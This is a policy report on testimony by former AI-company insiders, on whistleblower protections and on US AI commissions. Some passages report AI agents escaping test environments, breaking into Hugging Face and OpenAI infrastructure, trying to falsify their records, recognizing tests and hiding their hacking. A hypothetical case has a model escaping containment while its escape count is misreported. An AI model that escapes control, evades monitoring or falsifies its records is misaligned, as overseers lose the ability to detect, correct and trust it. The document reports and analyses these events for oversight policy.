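On September 17, 2024, Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four former insiders from AI companies. One was Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 as a member of OpenAI's board. He returned within days, and she left the board. Toner told the senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building artificial general intelligence. She said many people inside them thought they might succeed in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take only one to three. Her time on the board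 had convinced her that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when a lot of money is at stake.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had spent three years at the company, testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers there bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said artificial general intelligence could arrive in as little as three years. Senators could have followed up on the security claim the next day by asking OpenAI for its audits and access records, but the forecast could not be checked before September 2027. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified. Congress passed no law in response to their testimony.

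### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". AI company staff had issued warnings before, but Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader reaction this time, including from lawmakers who rarely took a strong part in AI debates.

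*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI, but also that "we need AI to flourish" and lawmakers should be deliberate. On the talk show *The View*, Ted Cruz pointed to the bill on catastrophic risks that he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar.

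Much of this was renewed support for existing plans, since Cruz's talks, the kill-switch bill and the Sanders–Casar proposal all predated the resignation. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and gave no sign of planning anything broader. The companies' leaders changed their positions more visibly. Within days, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to the Associated Press report *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). President Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax".

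### Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate

Daniel Kokotajlo was the former insider on the panel when Josh Hawley's subcommittee met on September 30. Coxon was not among the witnesses. Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI, which he left in 2024, had included forecasting the future of AI. He said he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly and partly so that he could speak more freely.

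Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028. He also explained why people might not notice if the AI systems doing that research went wrong. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so he expected good behavior in tests to become almost worthless as evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Researchers have also learned a good deal from models' written reasoning, but he thought that period was ending. And models are becoming so good at hacking that they might hide what they have done. METR found that OpenAI's agents had already tried to falsify their records.

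If Kokotajlo is right about testing, the House bill to have accredited auditors examine the most powerful models would achieve less than its sponsors hope. The auditors would also need to see how a company trains its models and uses them internally.

Kokotajlo asked for far more transparency about the industry. He said there had been several rogue swarms of agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. METR, he added, had been allowed to investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises. He compared this to letting an investigator into Jurassic Park to study one worker's death while blocking questions about the other dinosaur escapes. METR's own description of what its review left out supports his complaint.

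He also recommended shifting computing power away from the race to automate AI research. According to estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. Cutting that share to, say, 10 percent would slow the race, free capacity for customers and safety research, and lower prices. Kokotajlo wanted the government to step in because the companies had promised to slow down but had not yet meaningfully done so.

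A limit like this would be hard to enforce. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could label a lot of ordinary research as safety research. Kokotajlo proposed judging companies by whether their measured progress toward automated research slowed. But outsiders could apply that test only with the transparency he was asking for.

### The New York City Council hearing

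Five days later the New York City Council held a much longer hearing, which lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The council met as a Committee of the Whole, a format that includes all 51 members and that it had not used since 2022. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, chaired the hearing with Carmen De La Rosa. Menin argued that the city already regulated everything from barber shops to nail salons and should not wait for the federal government to deal with AI.

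The council had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*), but none of them came. Four of the companies agreed to send other people to testify under oath, and the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). SpaceXAI replied to the subpoena but sent nobody, and Menin planned to go to court.

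Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person at Menin's request (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can give legal cover to a witness who has signed a secrecy agreement, so it does not necessarily mean that the witness is reluctant.

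#### What the three former employees said

Coxon said his last work at Anthropic was an effort to automate himself. He said AI now wrote most of the code at the leading companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore", which he considered the biggest risk. Kokotajlo told the council that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had passed their alignment tests with reasonable-looking scores and that OpenAI had taken days to find out about the breach. He called the study of alignment "more like psychology than engineering", because companies train AI systems and do not really design them. A safety fix might therefore look permanent but turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later".

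Turner's account was narrower and more detailed. He left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a Pentagon contract that, he said, contained no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Turner said Google signed the contract before the two had finished evaluating his proposals (Gioino 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). His complaint was about how people would use AI rather than AI escaping control, but it bears on whether employees can fix such problems from inside a company.

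The witnesses also gave probabilities. Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Kokotajlo had told the New York Times in 2024 that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The 50 percent he gave at the Senate hearing referred to automated research. These figures describe different events under different assumptions, so they cannot simply be averaged or ranked.

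Kokotajlo also addressed the argument that caution would help China. According to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*, he said the United States had to stop its own companies from endangering people's lives, even if China later took similar risks. This reply is reasonable if the danger comes from American systems escaping control, but less convincing to someone who mainly fears that China will gain military superiority.

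#### What the companies could not answer

The former employees testified first, so the companies' representatives knew their testimony before giving their own. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the representatives' jobs. Logan Graham headed the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The others worked on policy: Morgan Dwyer at OpenAI, Shane Cahill at Meta and Alice Friend at Google.

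Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe, and none could. Dwyer said "I don't know", then argued that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because all of those were unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Cahill said he did not have the precise framework in front of him, according to BKReader. EPIC, a privacy group that also testified, noted that none of them could confirm that their company had liability insurance for a catastrophe.

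Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged, because nobody has an accepted method for calculating the risk and a precise figure might have misled the council. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. This raises the question of whether OpenAI had made such a case for the models it was training, and whether anyone outside the company had examined it. The insurance question was more useful than the probability question because it had a yes-or-no answer that the companies could look up. An insurer would also have to put a price on the risk.

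#### The ten bills

The council was considering ten bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

| Subject | Bill numbers | Chamber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Outside validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system | 2602 | Opposed unless limited to high-risk uses |
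| Rules for chatbots and disclosure of information about AI tools | 2599, 2603 | Supports transparency, but says the bills could cover routine software |
| A right to sue AI companies; a share of fines for whistleblowers | 2600, 2605 | Opposed |
| Reporting of AI incidents; deceptive deepfakes | 2601, 504 | Supports the aims, but wants more time for reports and narrower rules |
| Emergency planning; protection for workers who report dangers; algorithmic tools and jobs | 2604, 2606, 161 | General support for the first two |

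The package also required a kill switch. Carl Wilson, the council member who introduced bill 2603, said it would give consumers more information about the safety of models and hold companies accountable.

Tomkowitz objected most strongly to the validation bill. It did not separate the most powerful models from ordinary business software, so a shop might need approval before it could use a customer service chatbot. Companies would also have to comply with standards that did not yet exist. The Chamber pointed out that New York State had recently passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and doubted that the city needed another. The Chamber supported protecting employees who report dangers in good faith, but did not support paying them because it thought this would encourage speculative lawsuits.

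The former employees' evidence supports some of these bills more than others. Incident reporting and worker protections would help the council learn about failures like those Coxon and Kokotajlo described. Chatbot disclosures would do little about agents inside a laboratory in California, and a city has limited power over what happens there. The package also covered current harms, which EPIC urged the council to address.

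### Separating what they saw from what they predicted

Chris Painter of METR told the Senate that policymakers needed reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Former insiders often supply such facts, but they rarely separate them from their forecasts, which a committee has to check in a different way.

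| Claim | Type | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The Mark I containment did not allow for the force of escaping steam (Bridenbaugh, 1976) | Observation | Engineering tests, which confirmed it |
| Engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models (Saunders, 2024) | Observation | Security audits, access records, other engineers |
| Staff no longer check AI-written code carefully (Coxon, 2026) | Observation, generalized to several companies | Code review records, confidential interviews with staff |
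| Google signed the Pentagon contract before finishing its review (Turner, 2026) | Observation, partly secondhand | The contract's date, emails, testimony from the two executives |
| Artificial general intelligence in as little as three years (Saunders, 2024) | Forecast | Wait until September 2027; compare progress so far |
| A 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026) | Forecast | His record on many forecasts; measured progress |
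| Loss of control more likely than not (Coxon, 2026) | Forecast, conditional on the current path | Examine the reasoning and look for earlier warning signs |

Kokotajlo's statement that OpenAI took days to discover the breach shows how such a check can work. He no longer worked there, so he was repeating what others had found. By OpenAI's own account, at least eight days passed between the break-in and the alarm from its monitoring. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) put the time the models went unchecked at four days. The two figures measure different things, but both support Kokotajlo's statement that it took days.

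Coxon's claim about code is harder to check from outside, though it has some support. In a statement that Kokotajlo read to the Senate, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Two accounts from different companies do not prove that checking has declined generally. A committee with subpoena power could ask for figures on how much AI-written code humans review and compare them with earlier years.

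Turner named the people who could contradict him. One of them, Larter, appeared for Google DeepMind before a House of Commons committee eight days after the New York hearing, according to UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Kokotajlo and other researchers had testified in the session just before. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says the committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies immediately. This gives legislators a good chance to learn which facts the companies dispute.

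Forecasts take longer to check. Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that someone will automate AI research by the end of 2028, so he will not have been wrong if nobody does. One can judge him only over many predictions, and he has published enough to make this possible, including a year-by-year scenario in 2021 that ran to 2026. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to act on it, but legislators can ask a witness what evidence within a year or two would change the estimate, such as whether monitoring catches the next group of agents sooner.

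### How far to trust former insiders

Speaking anonymously about Coxon, the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. That is not a reason to think Coxon's prediction is false, though it may be a useful rule for lawmakers who often meet lobbyists. The same lawmaker supported an AI select committee, partly because it would spare other committees' staff from learning the subject.

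Coxon's short time at Anthropic is a better reason for doubt. In four months he could see how people worked, but not how the company's habits had changed over the years or how its leaders made major decisions. His earlier job at OpenAI reduces that doubt somewhat. Facebook made the same complaint about Haugen, who had stayed much longer, and she largely answered it with documents. Coxon's public warning rested more on his own word, so legislators have more reason to look for other evidence.

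Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, called Coxon "correct" and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years. Both still worked for Anthropic, so Coxon's warning was more than a disappointed employee's attack on a former employer. But their agreement is better evidence that some researchers hold this belief than that it is true, since all three may have relied on the same arguments.

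Witnesses who left industry are a self-selected group. People who are unusually worried are more likely to resign, and those who resign quietly for a better job rarely testify. Current employees who speak up are also self-selected. Democracy Now! reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees had called on the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Their appeal shows that the concern is not limited to a few eccentrics, but it does not show what the typical researcher thinks.

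Coxon's and Turner's estimates are much higher than those in a broader survey. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, but the survey came before the incidents of 2026. Those who stay in the industry may also be biased, because their salaries and shares depend on its success. Legislators would learn more from a confidential survey of all technical staff at the leading companies than from another panel of volunteers.

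How recent a witness's knowledge is matters mainly for claims about the present. Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for more than two years when he testified, a long time in this industry, so he relied on public reports and on statements from people still inside, such as Selsam. This made his testimony more like an outside expert's than an eyewitness's, and legislators should judge it by his sources and reasoning. Coxon had left less than a month before the New York hearing and Turner about four months before, so they were better placed to describe current practice.

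Personal interests could also have biased some of the testimony. Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that studies the risks he warns about, and Turner had lost an argument with his employer. Coxon gave up equity to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his estimate is accurate.

The hardest doubt to answer is that the probabilities cannot be verified, and it applies equally to reassuring estimates. A company that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe cannot show that the chance is negligible. Legislators can act without choosing between Coxon's number and Turner's. They could require companies to make the "extremely strong case" that Dwyer described and have outside experts examine it. How strong that case must be, and how much delay is worth accepting to get it, would still depend partly on how likely legislators think a catastrophe is.

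## What stops former employees from speaking and what protects them

People who leave an AI company are still bound by the confidentiality agreements they signed when they joined, and sometimes by further agreements they signed when they left. Breaking these agreements can be expensive. Whistleblower laws, which protect people who report wrongdoing or danger at work, override some of them, but legislators wrote most of those laws with fraud and other illegal conduct in mind.

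### Contracts, equity and trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement forbids a former employee to share information that the company has not published. Under such an agreement, a former engineer can usually say that a model is dangerous but cannot describe the unpublished test results that show it. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even true criticism based only on public information. The company can sue over either, and few engineers want to pay lawyers to find out whether a court would enforce the agreement.

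OpenAI used to back up such agreements by threatening employees' equity, the stake in the company that makes up much of their pay. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign a release with a lifelong non-disparagement clause or lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreement even forbade them to mention that it existed. Because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, former employees could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, and it reserved the right to exclude people.

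Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the Vox report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, although his signature was on company documents that contained it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week it dropped the threat and released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause, but not from their duty of confidentiality.

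Equity can still discourage current employees from speaking. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Engineers fired for speaking up lose any unvested equity, and courts have not settled whether the company would have to compensate them for it. Engineers whose visas depend on their employer could also lose the right to stay in the country.

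Trade-secret law applies even to people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. US federal law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a failed safety test does, though a company could argue that the result would help its competitors. Courts can order a person to keep quiet and award damages, and deliberate theft can bring up to ten years in prison.

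Since 2016 the law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This gives AI researchers limited protection, because many of the dangers that worry them involve no violation of law, and testimony at a televised hearing is not given "in confidence".

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

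On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

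According to the letter, the main legal problem is that ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of illegal acts. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, only laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Federal employees can also report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

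If an OpenAI engineer had noticed before July 2026 that the company's test agents could reach the internet, the engineer would have had the weakest protection just when a warning was most useful. This is because running a badly isolated test probably did not violate computer-crime law, though breaking into Hugging Face may have.

Even a worker with a legal right to speak must usually show a connection between the warning and the punishment. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern, but the public facts do not show who is right. A California law makes the connection easier to prove. If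 a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, courts presume that it was retaliating unless it can show otherwise.

### What a subpoena changes

A former employee who answers a committee's questions without a subpoena may be breaking a contract. If Congress issues a subpoena, refusing to answer a relevant question can be a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. American courts generally won't enforce a contract that would make someone defy a lawful order to testify. Many confidentiality agreements also allow disclosures that the law requires, though some oblige the employee to warn the company first, which gives it time to object. Threatening witnesses to keep them from testifying to Congress is a federal crime.

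The limits of this protection are less clear. A witness who answers the committee's questions is fairly well protected, but one who volunteers unrelated secrets, hands over files that nobody requested or repeats the details to a reporter is at greater risk. A subpoena does not by itself stop a company from firing a current employee or leaving a former one out of a share sale.

The New York City Council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, but it is doubtful that a city can compel people in another state to testify. If the council could not have enforced its subpoenas, a company could argue that the testimony was voluntary and that the contract still applied.

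Jeffrey Wigand, who had run research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had signed a confidentiality agreement. In November 1995 lawyers suing the tobacco industry subpoenaed him to testify in Mississippi, while a court in Kentucky, where he lived, ordered him to keep the company's secrets. He testified anyway and risked jail when he went home. Brown & Williamson also sued him, and dropped the case only as part of the industry's 1997 settlement with the states. Congress might have protected him better if he had testified at a legislative hearing instead of in a lawsuit, but the subpoena did not spare him the cost of defending himself. The simplest solution is for the company to waive the agreement, as Philip Morris did for its two nicotine researchers before they testified in 1994.

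### Laws in force and the federal bill

California and the European Union have adopted protections that cover AI workers specifically, and a bill in Congress would add federal ones.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |
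| Who | Employees of developers of the most powerful models whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | AI-related violations of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI |
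| Where | State attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power to act | The company's own channel, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation; attorney's fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law; the employer must disprove retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

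SB 53 also forbids contracts that would prevent these reports, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the law for protecting only warnings about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself need not meet that threshold. The narrow definition of an eligible employee is a bigger weakness. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

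Congress could also override the California law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to suspend state AI laws for three years, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft would override them too. The House draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would at least include its own section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

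U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would fill much of the gap in federal law. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that workers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

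The bill explicitly covers theft risks like the one William Saunders described to senators in 2024. It also protects testimony to Congress, but neither it nor SB 53 lists city councils among the bodies that can receive a report. A witness in Jacob Coxon's position in New York would therefore need other protection.

Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, worry that confidentiality agreements would still frighten people who do not know their rights. They want Congress to copy a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements impeded such reports.

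The bill had made little progress by late 2026. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, lists no activity after the bill was referred to the Senate committee that handles labor. In June 2026 Grassley and Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. The House had passed its version of the defense bill by mid-October, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's text, so the full Senate had probably not voted. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal.

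### A misreported safety test

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests whether a new model can break out of a closed environment. It gets out in 12 of 100 attempts, but the company's published safety report gives the number as two. A manager says the other ten did not count because the test was set up wrongly. The engineer does not believe this but cannot be certain.

SB 53 probably covers this engineer, whose job is to assess such risks. It also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer could report the discrepancy to the state attorney general. If the wrong number had appeared only in an internal memo, that ban might not apply. The engineer would then need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic danger, and 12 escapes from a test environment might not be enough. SB 53 would not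 protect a colleague in marketing who noticed the same discrepancy, but an older California law protects employees in general when they report a suspected violation of law.

The federal bill would let the engineer go directly to any member of Congress. The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would cause difficulty, because the company could say that it had reviewed the ten runs and discarded them for good reason. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, since even a cosmetic response might give an employer a defense. They are right that it invites litigation, but they overstate the burden when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. The bill protects information about conduct that someone "reasonably believes" to be a violation, and that standard seems to apply to both.

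An outside tester who found the discrepancy would have less protection. The bill covers a company's employees and contractors, but testers often work for separate organizations that partner with the developer without pay. METR's staff, whom OpenAI did not pay, might not be covered.

If the engineer worked in Dublin, EU rules would apply. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess serious risks, and the EU can fine a company for giving regulators misleading information. The engineer could report a suspected breach to the AI Office, which has had an anonymous online channel since November 2025. The engineer could also go to the press and keep the law's protection if the authorities took no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if the danger was imminent. SB 53 and the federal bill do not protect disclosures to the press.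 The engineer in San Francisco could also send a tip to the AI Office, but a European court could do little about a firing in California.

Copying test logs would be riskier for a former employee than describing them. The federal bill protects a "lawful act" of disclosure but does not specify whether taking company files counts as one. The EU directive protects people who obtain documents to reveal a breach, unless obtaining them was itself a crime.

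### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker reproduce the method, and a description of how a company trains its models could save a competitor years of work. Logs may contain customers' conversations or private data that an agent has stolen. Employees may also write less frankly about failures if they expect their memos to become public.

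*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends both security measures and whistleblower protections. It calls on the government to develop standards for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft, and to help companies stop competitors from training models on the outputs of American ones. The two aims are compatible if the law controls who receives the information whistleblowers disclose. None of these concerns justifies a ban on criticism that reveals no confidential information.

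A designated official can receive a report without revealing it to the company's competitors, but the official must be able to understand it. A lawyer in an attorney general's office, for example, might not know whether the company was right to discard ten test runs. Fist and colleagues propose a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose specialists could help with such questions.

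Legislators can also take evidence in a closed session. Senate rules expressly allow committees to close a meeting to protect trade secrets, while House rules mention national security and sensitive law-enforcement information but not trade secrets. The company would still have to trust the members to keep its secrets, since the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. A committee can keep the public informed by hearing the technical details in private and then asking about the results in public. In the San Francisco example, the public would need to know that the model had escaped 12 times, not two, but not how it got out.

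## Commissions and task forces on AI in the United States

Between 2018 and 2025, four American bodies, none with subpoena power, tried to weigh the evidence on AI and turn it into proposals. Congress enacted a good deal of what a national security commission recommended, mostly on spending and on how the Pentagon is organized. In California, a small group of scholars advised the governor, who signed a safety law based partly on their report less than four months after it was published. The Senate's closed forums and a House task force produced long lists of recommendations but very little law.

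| Body | Founding text | Who took part | Time to report | Main advice | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–21 | Section 1051 of the defense act for 2019 | 15 commissioners, 12 of them chosen by congressional committee leaders | Two and a half years from the law | Much more money for AI research; new talent and structures in government | Numerous provisions in defense acts, but not the main spending target |
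| Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | None; a plan announced by the majority leader | Four senators as hosts, 165 guests | Eight months from the first forum | $32 billion a year for AI; committees to write the laws | No general AI law |
| House Task Force on AI, 2024 | An announcement by both party leaders | 24 representatives | Ten months | 89 recommendations, with regulation left mostly to existing agencies | No law enacting the package |
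| California working group on frontier models, 2024–25 | The governor's announcement when he vetoed SB 1047 | Three leaders and about 20 other researchers | Under nine months | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside assessment | SB 53, without mandatory audits |

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

On August 13, 2018, President Trump signed the defense act that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to AIP, the key lawmaker behind the commission was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging military threats. Congress asked the commission how the United States could "advance the development" of AI to meet its security needs. Congress also asked it to cover ethics and the risks of military use, but its main job was to speed up AI development.

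The chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees chose one commissioner each. The secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, became vice chairman. The other members included an AI scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a university president and a former member of the Federal Communications Commission. Four commissioners worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud business.

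The law placed the commission "in the executive branch", although members of Congress appointed most of its commissioners. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) objected that this arrangement violated the separation of powers and said he would treat the commission as independent. Where the commission belonged soon mattered for public access. In its first year it received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public. The privacy group EPIC sued for access.

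A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an agency and had to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to open its meetings under the law on federal advisory committees, rejecting its argument that it could not be subject to both laws at once. The commission then held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. NSCAI's *Final Report* calls transparency one of the commission's two guiding principles, but the commission opened its deliberations to the public only after the court order. The U.S. Congress's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023) places a later, 12-member commission in the legislative branch, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

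The National Security Commission on AI was due to deliver its first report by February 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*, but the full commission did not meet until March. Congress later gave it more time. According to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), the commissioners sent an initial report in July 2019, two interim reports and several memos before unanimously approving the final report on March 1, 2021.

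According to Defense One (2021), the commissioners' main proposals included raising annual federal funding for non-defense research to $32 billion by 2026, creating a degree-granting academy to train technologists for the civil service, and setting up a high-level committee to promote new technology in the Pentagon. They also wanted intelligence agencies to fully automate many of their tasks by 2030, VentureBeat reported. They were more cautious about safeguards, calling for agencies to assess the risks of the AI systems they use and for a task force to consider legal limits. EPIC complained that the commissioners had proposed no binding limits and had declined to endorse a ban on autonomous weapons.

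#### How its advice got into law

The commission made recommendations as it worked, so Congress was able to put some of them into the defense act for 2021 before the final report appeared. Eleven days after the report's release, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented it to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony*. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired one of the subcommittees, and Stefanik was its ranking member. Later that year the two added nearly a dozen of the commission's proposals to the House committee's version of the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. Congress also required reports on what the Pentagon was doing about the recommendations and how much it was spending on each activity, a provision cataloged in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal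 Year 2022, Section 247*.

Jordan Tama's research on earlier commissions would not have predicted this. NSCAI had a broad mandate, members of Congress had appointed most of its commissioners, and there had been no crisis. But its proposals could be attached to the defense act that Congress passes every year, and several of the legislators who had chosen the commissioners helped write that act. The commission also supplied draft legislative text. It mostly advised the government to spend, hire or reorganize, which is easier for Congress to accept than new duties for companies.

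The commission's overall achievement is harder to judge. In a September 2021 post that EPIC reproduced, it said its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", but most bills never become law and some of these might have appeared anyway. Its largest funding proposal, $32 billion, had not been adopted three years after the final report, when senators were still asking for the same amount.

The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, as its president. Both men attended the Senate's forums two years later.

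### The Senate's closed forums and the roadmap

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, announced a series of private meetings on AI because he thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough. He hosted them with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, pieced together who attended and what they discussed. The nine forums took place between September 13 and December 6 and covered subjects from elections and copyright to "doomsday scenarios".

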